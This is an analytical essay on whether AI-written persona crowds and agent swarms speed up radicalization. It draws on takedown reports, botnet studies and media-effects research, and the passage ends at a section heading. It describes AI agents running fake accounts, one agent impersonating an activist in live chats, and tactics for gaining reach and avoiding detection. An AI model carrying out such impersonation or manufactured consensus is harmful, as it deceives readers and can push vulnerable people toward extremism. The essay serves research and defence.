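# Does manufactured social proof from AI personas accelerate radicalization?

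## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs, or to support or take part in political violence. Most theories describe it as social, with friends, recruiters and fellow members supplying both arguments and the sense that other people see things the same way. Language models now let a single operator imitate that social support with dozens or thousands of accounts that look like separate people and agree with one another. It is an open and fairly new question whether these accounts draw people into extremism as real people do.

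A reader comes across a post on a public forum that blames a minority for his town's decline and calls violence against them self-defence. He half agrees and scrolls on. A week later he sees the same post, unchanged, with thirty approving replies. A language model wrote the replies, and one operator runs all thirty accounts. One persona is a nurse who writes that she has noticed the same thing at work. Another is a former soldier who thanks the poster for having the courage to say it. Several are people of about the reader's age who admit that they too had doubts at first.

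Both times, the post is propaganda, meaning material that a group or government makes and spreads to win people to its cause. Only the replies are new, and the question is how much they add.

### The terms

Radicalization can be cognitive, which means adopting extremist beliefs, or behavioural, which means supporting or committing political violence. Recruitment is narrower and means joining an extremist group or network. People can adopt extremist beliefs without ever joining a group, and some join because a friend did and adopt the ideology later, so attitude surveys are poor evidence about recruitment.

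Social proof is the tendency to treat what many others appear to think or do as a guide to what is true or acceptable. It depends on people believing that many others hold a view, whether or not those others exist. It combines two kinds of influence, which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. Under informational influence, people move towards others' view because they take the agreement as evidence. They might reason, for example, that thirty people, including a nurse, are unlikely to have all imagined the same thing. Under normative influence, people move towards others' view to win acceptance or avoid disapproval.

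Informational influence depends on the reader believing that the thirty formed their opinions separately. Normative influence depends on him caring what they think of him, so it should be weak for somebody who reads silently and never posts. A fake crowd that agrees too neatly could also cause reactance, in which people who sense pressure sometimes resist it or move the other way.

An AI persona is an account or character with an invented identity whose messages a language model writes. A simulated crowd is several AI personas under one controller, posing as independent people who agree. An AI swarm is a more sophisticated simulated crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in Science, gives the fullest definition. A swarm's agents keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone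 and content, adapt in real time to people and platforms, run with minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. The article contrasts swarms with coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Those older campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing levels of automation, from a propagandist with a chatbot to a full swarm. At the lowest level, people use a model to write or translate messages. Above that, human operators direct a set of distinct synthetic personas, which is all that the thirty replies require. At higher levels, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the highest level, which the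 paper treats as speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The paper reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had deployed thousands of autonomous bots on social media. The two accounts may differ mainly in how strictly they define autonomy, since a bot can post unsupervised without a memory or a plan. Either way, simpler operations exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) includes an Iranian case of mass commenting.

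### What would count as acceleration

One comparison is between the post alone and the same post with its crowd. The crowd effect is the change that the number of agreeing voices produces when the arguments stay constant. Isolating it is hard because replies do more than show agreement. The nurse's reply adds testimony. Thirty replies repeat the claim, and people tend to rate a repeated statement as truer, a bias psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The replies also count as engagement, so a ranking algorithm may show the post to more readers. Any of these could make converts even if the number of people agreeing had no influence. A clean experiment would hold arguments and repetition equal and vary only how many people seem to share the view. A moderator deciding whether to remove the accounts has to consider the combined effect of the crowd, testimony, repetition and ranking.

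Another comparison is between a fake crowd run by AI and one run by people. Fake crowds are older than language models, and a few real fanatics can look like far more people than they are. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026), a review article on AI and radicalization, cites a count in which ten accounts produced 69 percent of the overtly violent posts in the United States on the messaging platform Telegram. If thirty paid employees could write replies just as convincing as the model's, AI adds nothing to the effect on any one reader. It could still matter a great deal, because it would cut the cost of each crowd and let one operator run a thousand of them. Testing that claim about volume requires evidence on reach, whereas testing whether AI crowds are more convincing requires experiments on readers.

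The word "accelerate" is also loose. It could mean that a crowd radicalizes more people, radicalizes them faster, or takes them further. Suppose that 10,000 people see the propaganda without a crowd, and ten of them come to think the violence justified, after nine months on average. With a crowd, twenty might come to think so, or the same ten might do so in three months. Or the same ten might still take nine months, but three of them, instead of one, might go on to join a group.

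These effects are easy to confuse. If researchers stop counting at three months, AI personas that only made people radicalize sooner will appear to have radicalized more people. An hour-long experiment can't measure change over months. The practical stakes also differ. Speeding up the radicalization of someone who would have radicalized anyway does less harm than radicalizing someone who wouldn't have, but it leaves family and police less time to notice.

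### Models of the path

Moving "further" implies a path, which the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam described in 2005 as a staircase that narrows as it rises. Even among people who feel deprived and unfairly treated, nearly everyone stays on the ground floor. Some climb in search of redress. Those who conclude that they have no effective voice become receptive to leaders who turn their anger on an out-group. A few go on to accept a terrorist organization as legitimate and the out-group as evil, and the top step is carrying out an attack.

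In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2016) separate radical opinion from radical action, whereas a staircase suggests that action follows from belief. They draw a pyramid for each. The opinion pyramid runs from people who are neutral up to people who feel a personal moral duty to commit violence. The action pyramid runs from passive people, through legal activists, to terrorists. They separate the two because they observe that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them, a figure that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, repeats in its summary. People can also climb the action pyramid without strong opinions, for example out of loyalty to a friend. So an experiment in which readers warm to an extreme statement shows movement in the opinion pyramid, and most people who move there will not act on their views.

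Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain radicalization through three ingredients, whereas others describe a series of steps. The ingredients are a need to feel that one matters, a narrative that presents violence as a way to matter, and a network of people who vouch for the narrative and honour those who follow it. In these terms, propaganda supplies the narrative, and a simulated crowd is an attempt to fake the network.

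### Where bot swarms come in

Kunst and colleagues add AI to models like these. Their path has four stages. In *exposure*, recommendation algorithms show a person extreme or nearly extreme material, often without the person looking for it. In *reinforcement*, personalized feeds and group suggestions surround the person with agreement until curiosity turns into endorsement. In *group integration*, the person comes to identify with an extremist community and grows ready to act. *Violent action* may still need a trigger, such as an attack on the person's own group or a call from a leader. People can stall, return to an earlier stage or leave, and a trusted friend outside the bubble can be enough to get them out.

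Bot swarms appear in the first three stages. During exposure, they like and repost material so that algorithms show it to more people. During reinforcement, they create a false consensus, as the thirty replies do on a small scale. During group integration, they pose as members of the community, so that when a newcomer voices a violent idea, several apparent peers quickly treat it as normal and justified.

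The framework is a theoretical synthesis of findings from psychology, computer science and criminology. Kunst and colleagues, who call it "a hypothetical guide", did not expose anyone to a swarm and measure the result. They consider boosting by swarms a plausible forecast that is not yet sufficiently documented, and they write that swarm-made consensus "awaits direct testing". Nobody knows yet whether bonds with synthetic companions motivate people as strongly as bonds with human ones.

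Causes are hard to establish even where data exist. A 2016 internal Facebook analysis attributed 64 percent of all extremist group joins to the platform's suggestions, but the review acknowledges that those users might have found the groups by searching. One test that Kunst and colleagues propose is close to the case of the thirty replies. Researchers would place participants among AI bots that profess extreme beliefs and see whether participants with a strong need to belong begin to voice more extreme views and hold them with more certainty.

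### Three positions

The case for treating simulated crowds as a new accelerant of radicalization begins with the value of independent judgment. The average judgment of a large group can beat an expert's, but only if the members judge separately. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI personas fakes this independence by spreading one controller's opinion in many voices across communities that seem to have little in common, and that readers follow the apparent norm more than the evidence. Kunst and colleagues add that a human recruiter can groom only so many people at once, and that human comrades sometimes show doubt or fear, which can slow radicalization. Software has no such limit on numbers and need never show doubt or fear.

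This is a serious argument, but the Science article and the radicalization review are not independent sources for it. BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026) credits Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst with leading the Science article, and both also co-wrote the review. Schroeder and colleagues qualify the argument by saying that their pathways of harm depend on how platforms rank, moderate and sell attention. Milan Obaidi, who also co-wrote the review, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) that AI does not create radicalization "out of the blue" and acts on people who are already at risk.

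Sceptics doubt that such campaigns change many minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as unsettled. One example in the Science article supports the sceptics. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its human-operated campaign on Twitter in 2016, one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues answer that cost, pace and slow trial and error limited the human operators, and that AI can lift those limits. Perhaps it can, but nobody has yet observed the effects they predict.

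One better reply is that persuasion may not be the aim. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president from social media into Google searches. Such a campaign could contribute to the exposure stage without directly changing anyone's opinion. The other reply, from Kunst and colleagues, is that violent extremism is a tail phenomenon, so an effect on a few susceptible people would disappear in an average. This is true, but the same reasoning could defend almost any claimed effect against almost any null result, so it needs evidence about those susceptible people.

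Some researchers think one person alone with one chatbot for weeks is a larger risk than a crowd of AI personas. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* describes AI as a "cognitive environment" in which an isolated and aggrieved person's ideas develop with plenty of validation and little challenge. The usual example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas morning 2021, aged 19, to kill Queen Elizabeth II. According to ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages in the preceding weeks with a chatbot he had created on the companion app Replika. The New Republic mentions at least five more cases, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks.

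Someone who consults a chatbot about a plan did not necessarily get the motive from it. Cases that came to light because they ended in an attack also can't show how many people had similar conversations and did nothing. One proponent of this view, writing for GNET, the research network that documented those five cases, accepts that the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not prove a single causal pathway. Kunst and colleagues worry about both companions and crowds, so the two fears are compatible. But if one agreeable voice is enough to radicalize someone, the other twenty-nine may add very little.

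### From thirty replies to one recruit

Several things have to happen before the AI personas replying to the post can recruit a reader. Their replies have to survive moderation and reach someone receptive, who has to take them for separate people. He has to treat their number as evidence, and it has to influence him more than the post or a patient chatbot would have alone. His idea of what people like him believe and would tolerate has to shift enough that acting on the belief seems less lonely or less risky. The accounts then have to give him something like belonging or connect him with people who can. Finally, he has to join a group or take action.

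If one reader in five got through each of those six steps, about one in 15,000 would complete all of them. A simulated crowd draws in more people only if it raises the fraction who get through some steps without lowering the fraction at others by as much. It could lower them, for instance, by provoking reactance in readers who notice that the thirty strangers sound alike.

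## How simulated crowds are built and whom they reach

Whether the thirty accounts survive moderation and reach the reader depends partly on how the operator runs them.

### From writing aid to swarm

In the simplest operations, people run the accounts and use a language model as a writing aid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a case from Kenya in which one person had Claude write political tweets in batches of fifty and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The operator supplied the talking points and hashtags, and still needed accounts to post from. Even this modest use of AI can help a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues, in their paper on automated disinformation in Africa, cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss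 of credibility in a survey experiment.

With centrally managed personas, software also runs the accounts. It stores each persona's identity, sends out the posts and tracks the results, while a person picks the topics and targets. Anthropic traced one such system to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia as a service. The operators used Claude to build dashboards that managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and logged the likes and views the accounts produced for each target.

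Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified fox8, an early network with AI-written personas, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). Its 1,140 Twitter accounts posted text from ChatGPT alongside stolen photos, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted dubious websites. Yang and Menczer found them because some had mistakenly posted refusals in which ChatGPT called itself an AI language model. Software for detecting machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones.

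In a swarm, the operator supplies a goal and the agents divide up the work. Schroeder and colleagues do not include harm in their definition of a swarm, so a researcher can establish that one exists without showing that it caused harm.

The difference would show up after the reader answers. Suppose he writes back to the nurse and ignores the soldier. Someone managing the personas by hand would have to notice this and decide what the nurse says next. In a swarm, the agents would detect it themselves, let the nurse take the lead, and have her remember him the following week. The reader could not tell the two systems apart on the first evening, but over several months only the managed version would need staff for every reader who wrote back.

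Schroeder and colleagues expect mixtures of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. People would contribute local knowledge, credibility and judgment, and the models would contribute volume, translation and consistent personas. Anthropic's cases fit this forecast, since each has some parts of a swarm but lacks others. In a network aligned with an Iranian exile movement, a shared AI agent kept long-term memory files and could keep producing material without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved the output. In Bangladesh, one person's program wrote fake news stories in fixed batches and queued YouTube videos well in advance. It needed little supervision but could not adapt to its audience.

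### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

The best candidates for real swarms come from the New York Times investigation that the Jerusalem Post summarized. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that the operators built agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents then opened networks of fake accounts on their own on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. US officials told the reporters that this was one of the first times agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages.

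A syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The officials and researchers considered all the campaigns crude.

These claims rest largely on officials who were not authorized to speak publicly, and the article gives no data that outsiders could check. An agent that opens an account and posts to it is automating clerical work. The officials also describe coordination, but nothing in the article shows agents learning from the people they talked to or dividing tasks among themselves. The article therefore does not document a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it.

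Meta seems to have published its own account of the Iranian network, which allows a partial check of the Times article. According to the article, agent-generated accounts posed as everyday Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views to nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. They posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, tagged real journalists and politicians, and had about 79,400 Instagram followers.

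Meta attributes the work to human operators and says only that AI generated some of the content. It also says that threat actors in general have not yet used agents "extensively at scale". The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked, since a platform has records of logins and posts but may not be able to tell what software an operator is running. Or the label "agent-run" may overstate how much the software did. In either case, most of the audience Meta counted came from 31 Instagram accounts, some of them meme pages, and a few people could have run those accounts by hand.

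IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official told the Times that its agents created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming elections and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, disputed this. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. He said the agents left comments to boost engagement but were not very successful, and described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

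Posting on both sides of an election fits Sellek's explanation, since a researcher testing detection would not care who won. It also fits an attempt to inflame an argument, or a demonstration for future clients. Sellek had an interest in describing the campaign as small and harmless, so his assessment of its success is weak evidence. Accounts are easy to buy in bulk, but if the figure of 1,000 working accounts out of 10,000 is right, an operator who wants a lasting crowd of a thousand may have to buy many more than that.

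Two Six Technologies, a US contractor that tracks influence operations, concludes that Russian and Chinese operators use AI to improve their content but have not widely adopted agents to create accounts. It estimates that inauthentic accounts from the two countries halved their posting on X between 2024 and 2026, while each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 such accounts active. The company can count only the fake accounts it recognizes, however, and a well-run swarm of AI accounts would be hard to recognize.

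### Accounts, followers and breakout

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the spread of influence operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later worked on influence operations at OpenAI, devised it for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Category One covers activity in one community on one platform. Category Two covers activity that either stays in its starting community on each of several platforms or spreads to several communities on one platform. In Category Three, material spreads among several communities on several platforms. Category Four requires coverage in mainstream media, and Category Five requires celebrities to pass the material on. An operation reaches Category Six if it provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or if it calls for violence.

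The scale measures how far material has spread, which is weak evidence of how many people believe it. It also fits extremism awkwardly, because under Nimmo's definition a campaign that called for violence would belong in Category Six even if only a few dozen people had seen it.

The table shows the clearest cases of fake accounts in the companies' 2026 reports. Meta gives follower counts but no breakout ratings or figures for genuine engagement.

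| Network | Reported by | Fake accounts | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | Meta | 35 | About 79,400 Instagram followers | None |
| Israeli influence-for-hire network | Meta | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Page followers | None |
| Iranian accounts posing as African activists | Meta | 34, plus 13 Pages and a Group | About 12,800 Page followers and 4,200 Instagram followers | None |
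| French agency's network of fake newsrooms | Anthropic | More than 320 on X | Little observable engagement | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | About 1,000 on X | Millions of views, by the operators' own unverified count | Two |
| UAE-directed campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | About 300 | Not confirmed | Three |
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic | Not given | No real people reached | One |

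OpenAI's 2026 reports also describe fake personas whose social media posts seemed to attract little attention. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills or attacked US tariffs. Most of their posts drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level on its impact scale. Related accounts also targeted OpenAI with false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The October report on "false front" operations describes Iranian operators who placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators also used fake accounts to post AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to attract little attention.

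Anthropic also found that most of the content it identified drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. Its highest rating, Category Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write scripts and broadcast them on a local FM station founded by the Wagner Group. The station already had listeners, so the operation did not need to simulate a crowd.

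OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings are not fully comparable. OpenAI put a Russian operation built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, at the lower end of Category Three because there were some signs that it had reached authentic audiences. Anthropic also put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three. Its videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them, so the operation seems closer to Category Two by OpenAI's standard.

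Follower counts are also unreliable. They measure how many accounts clicked "follow", and some of those accounts may be fake. In an earlier Meta takedown, reported by The Record, an Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but minimal engagement from real users. OpenAI found that only one account in another operation had a substantial following, with 17,000 followers. That account dated from 2014, posted for three days under another name, and then stayed silent until 2024, so the operation may not have attracted those followers itself. The 79,400 followers of the Iranian accounts posing as Americans could therefore be a real audience for political memes, an inflated number, or some of both.

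Advertising can also produce a large following. A network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, spent about $21,400 on advertisements and had 184,200 followers on its Facebook Pages, the second-largest audience that Meta describes. The advertisements were patriotic and avoided politics, but the operators began adding political posts once the Pages had an audience.

The Israeli network comes closest to the thirty replies because it combined hostile posts about a minority with a fake crowd of commenters. This influence-for-hire operation posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists, and some of its posts were anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material for audiences in France, Britain and Australia. Groups of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments under the posts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". Meta does not say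 whether the posts called for violence or how many real people read the comments.

### Extremist and terrorist groups

These operations served governments, political parties or paying clients, and none belonged to a terrorist group. Most were meant to win an election, damage a rival or make a government look good. Extremist groups have more use for a crowd that makes violence look normal, but no takedown record clearly shows an extremist group running one with AI personas.

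Meta's chapter on terrorist organizations, the most direct check, describes more conventional methods. A group on the border of Afghanistan and Pakistan ran official media accounts and recruited fighters by approaching young people individually on Messenger. Meta removed about 1,600 of the group's accounts, pages and groups in September 2025. A Colombian group spread its propaganda radio through fake accounts that posed as independent news outlets and directed listeners to channels on encrypted messaging services. Unlike a simulated crowd, these accounts did not pose as ordinary people who agree.

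In the largest case, Meta removed about 8,900 accounts and other assets over 2025 and early 2026 from a group active in Syria and Iraq. In Western Europe, especially Germany, the group's accounts worked in coordinated networks and amplified one another's posts. They targeted young people with themes of identity, belonging and purpose and directed them to other messaging platforms. From the outside this resembles a simulated crowd, but Meta does not say whether separate supporters ran the accounts or a few people ran many each.

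Meta may have had no reason to find out whether terrorist groups use simulated crowds. It removes state influence networks for deceiving people about who runs them, so its investigators have to show that the accounts are fake. It removes terrorist accounts for supporting a banned organization, and an account that praises the group breaks the rules whether a real teenager or a language model runs it. Meta could therefore remove a terrorist group's simulated crowd and count it in its ordinary enforcement figures without anyone noticing that the accounts were simulated.

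Anthropic's report describes the case nearest to AI-assisted recruitment by a militant movement. It involves accounts linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exile opposition movement that the United States listed as a terrorist organization until 2012. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network also sorted people inside Iran by traits such as age, city, political alignment and arrest history to tailor its messages. Its posts used AI-generated speakers who looked like ordinary Iranians, and automated Instagram accounts coordinated the timing of their posts.

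Anthropic describes the aim as recruitment inside Iran but does not report that anyone joined, and it rated the operation Category Two. The most intimate part of the campaign relied on impersonating one trusted person, which suggests that these operators expected a friend to be more persuasive than a crowd of strangers.

The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, writes that state and nonstate actors are using AI to produce propaganda in bulk and distribute it through bots. This is plausible because the tools are cheap, but the claim is general and does not show that any particular group has built a simulated crowd.

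Extremists organized to amplify themselves long before language models. J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan, in *The ISIS Twitter Census* (2015), estimated that supporters of Islamic State used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts between September and December 2014, though not all at the same time. They attributed much of the group's success on the platform to between 500 and 2,000 hyperactive accounts, which posted in concentrated bursts. A burst of posts on one hashtag could make the group look much more popular than it was and carry its material to people who did not follow its supporters.

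Islamic State also automated part of this work. In an article for The Atlantic in June 2014, Berger described an app called the Dawn of Glad Tidings, which let a central operator post the group's messages from the accounts of supporters who had installed it. It sent almost 40,000 tweets in one day as Islamic State fighters advanced into Mosul.

The main difference from a simulated crowd is that real people ran most of these accounts. Someone who replied to one might reach a committed supporter who could answer questions and make introductions. Readers who concluded that thousands of people backed Islamic State were mostly right, even if the bursts exaggerated the number. AI personas would let a group with twenty supporters appear to have thousands, which would help small groups more than large ones.

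Twitter's suspensions limited the group's reach, but they also isolated its remaining supporters from everyone else. Berger and Morgan warned that this isolation could speed up and intensify radicalization among those who still found their way in. If they were right, a small crowd inside a closed community might matter more than a large one in public, and public follower counts would not reflect this.

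### How a small network gains reach

A network with few real followers can try to reach more people by posting early comments from fake accounts, which the platform's ranking system may count as a sign of interest. Some people who then see the post may respond, and their genuine responses spread it further. Meta says the automated comments in the Israeli network were meant to boost reach in this way. Comments can serve this purpose without persuading anyone.

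NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that regularly tests the market for fake engagement, bought more than 100,000 units of it in its latest experiment. Over 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms delivered them. The centre found that fake engagement was still cheap and easy to buy, although some platforms were removing more of it. One person using the Malaysian system asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Fake accounts are also plentiful. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan and believes that someone was probably storing them until they were old enough to look genuine.

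Buying engagement does not guarantee that the ranking system will promote a post. In a Chinese-origin operation that OpenAI described in 2025 and rated Category Two, the only replies and reposts often came from the operators' other accounts. High volume without credible accounts does even worse on Meta's platforms. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, keeps trying to place large numbers of ads there, but Meta says it typically blocks them before anyone sees them.

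The other method is to enter communities that already exist. The Iranian network aimed at African audiences invented researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, gave them profile pictures of local people, and posted in local activists' Facebook Groups. The Israeli operators sent a small cluster of bots into local Groups during New York's mayoral campaign. The operators behind the Burke Institute answered real users' posts on Substack and asked them to follow its account. This takes patience. David Agranovich of Meta told reporters, in comments published by The Record, that such networks often build credibility and relationships before introducing their message.

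Bao Tran Truong and colleagues compared tactics like these in a simulation, *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They added fake accounts, which posted only material of the lowest quality, to a real Twitter follower network. At each step, a simulated user either posted something new or reshared something from a short feed, favouring messages that were appealing, recent or already popular. The researchers measured the damage as the fall in the average quality of what users saw.

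The fake accounts used three tactics. In infiltration, they got more real users to follow them. In deception, they posted more appealing content, and in flooding, they posted more often. They could also target particular users, such as influential ones or people prone to sharing misinformation. Infiltration did the most damage. Flooding the network with appealing content increased the damage, while targeting particular users reduced it. Highly influential accounts also made the network easier to manipulate.

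Infiltration works so well in the simulation because a follower receives everything a fake account posts and may reshare it to other real users. Those users get the message from someone they chose to follow, so the operator no longer needs the ranking system to reach them.

However, the result depends on generous assumptions. Truong and colleagues set the share of real users who follow the fake accounts, so the simulation shows the effects of successful infiltration but not how hard it is to achieve. Followers never grow suspicious and leave, and the platform never removes a fake account. Users reshare posts without judging their quality. Most importantly, users in the simulation have no beliefs, so it cannot show anyone becoming more extreme.

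In the simulation, concentrating on susceptible users limited the spread of low-quality material across the whole network. That would disappoint someone who wanted to pollute public debate, but a recruiter may not care about the whole network. If his posts reach only twelve susceptible people, he may consider that a success, even though it is a minor effect by the simulation's measure.

The takedown records loosely fit the simulation. Accounts that real people chose to follow, such as meme pages and fake local media, gathered tens of thousands of followers, while accounts that mainly commented or reposted usually drew little attention. But the operators of those pages also used advertising and bought engagement, and many of the commenting accounts existed only to promote the pages, so it's hard to tell how much each tactic contributed.

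### What takedowns cannot show

Companies can report only the networks they find. Meta says it still identifies AI-assisted networks through behaviour and technical traces, which are hard to hide completely, and every influence network in its August report used generative AI in some form. This is evidence that networks using AI can still be detected, but it gives no information about the networks Meta missed. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet because its operators were careless, and a more careful operator would have filtered out the chatbot refusals that exposed it.

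Open models widen this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI can spot an operation while operators are still drafting posts, because the drafting happens on the companies' systems. They can't do this when operators run DeepSeek on private hardware, as those behind the agent campaigns in the Times investigation did, so developers' reports may be least able to cover the most autonomous operations. Anthropic also can't follow an operation once it goes live and has to rely on other people's research to learn what happened next. It says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to what is typical.

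Early removal also partly explains the low reach. Anthropic banned the French agency's account before its fake newsrooms could build an audience, and Meta removed the Iranian network at 41,000 followers, before it had grown large. Nobody knows how far either would have spread if left alone, so it goes too far to say that these campaigns failed because simulated crowds do not work, or that they would have succeeded without the takedowns.

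Any one company may also see only a small part of an operation's audience. Meta counted about 200 followers on Facebook Pages and about 200 on Instagram for the Burke Institute operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the same operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

This seriously limits research on radicalization, because extremist groups deliberately move people out of public view. The Colombian group and the group active in Syria and Iraq both used public accounts to send people to messaging services. A newcomer might spend months in a private chat of forty people. If a simulated crowd posed as fellow members there, it would have no public follower count and might never appear in a takedown report.

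Meta's prevention work provides rare data on the people who follow real terrorist accounts. After removing the accounts aimed at Germany, it sent warnings to about 8,000 users aged 13 to 34 who had followed at least one account it had disabled for terrorism. In Pakistan, a similar campaign reached about 130,000 younger users with connections to disabled accounts. Both figures measure contact, however slight, and Meta designed the Pakistani campaign to include people with only tangential connections. Nobody has published a comparable count for a simulated crowd, so researchers cannot say what share, if any, of the 79,400 people or bots following the Iranian meme accounts were susceptible to extremism.

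None of these records measures belief. When OpenAI writes that a campaign does not appear to have shifted public opinion, it is inferring this from likes, replies and views. That is reasonable for a campaign that almost nobody saw, but engagement is a poor measure of what silent readers think. The reader in the opening example read thirty replies without answering any or following anyone. He would have added one view to the thread whether or not the replies changed his mind.

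## What propaganda and a single chatbot do without a crowd

Takedown reports don't capture people who read without responding, but researchers can ask such readers about their beliefs in an experiment. Experiments on extremist media and persuasive chatbots therefore provide the baseline for judging whether a simulated crowd has a larger effect.

### Extremist media

There is little experimental evidence on extremist media. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) reviewed 53 studies. Only four were experiments, with 3,196 participants in total. On average, people who saw material that might radicalize them came out 0.08 standard deviations more radical than people who saw something else. With an effect that small, a random person who had seen the material would be more radical than a random person who hadn't about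 52 times in 100. The uncertainty range runs from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true average effect could be zero. Among people with aggressive personalities, the effect was 0.13.

Only one of the four experiments used real extremist propaganda, a six-minute Islamic State video. The others used violent political messages, slanted news stories, clips from action films and footage of protests. All four tested a single exposure, so they are decent evidence that seeing violent or upsetting media once does not radicalize the average person, but weak evidence about someone who watches propaganda every night for months.

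The other 49 studies mostly asked people what media they used and what they believed. Television use had almost no relation to radical beliefs, with a correlation of 0.01 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Coming across radical material online had a stronger relation, with correlations of 0.24 with radical beliefs and 0.23 with radical behaviour. Seeking it out or engaging with it had correlations of 0.22 and 0.28, respectively. The difference between coming across the material and seeking it out is small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

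A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, roughly six times the experimental estimate. Part of the gap could be real, since the surveys capture months or years of exposure. But 45 of the studies measured exposure and beliefs at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. People who already sympathize with a movement look for its material. Low self-control or a taste for risk may lead someone to both extremist websites and extremist views. People who care about a subject also remember seeing it. When one study in the review followed people over time and controlled for their earlier beliefs and their exposure to violence, the correlation disappeared.

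The similar correlations for beliefs and behaviour are odd, because media use usually correlates more strongly with attitudes than with behaviour. Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest that radical material may most affect people who already hold radical views, by confirming those views and connecting these people with others who share them. If so, an experiment on ordinary volunteers would miss the people it affects most.

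The review contains little evidence on crowds. People who felt attached to their online networks were somewhat more radical, with a correlation of 0.20, but removing one study lowers it to 0.07. The reviewers found only one usable estimate for giving and receiving likes, and little evidence on echo chambers.

### One conversation with a persuasive model

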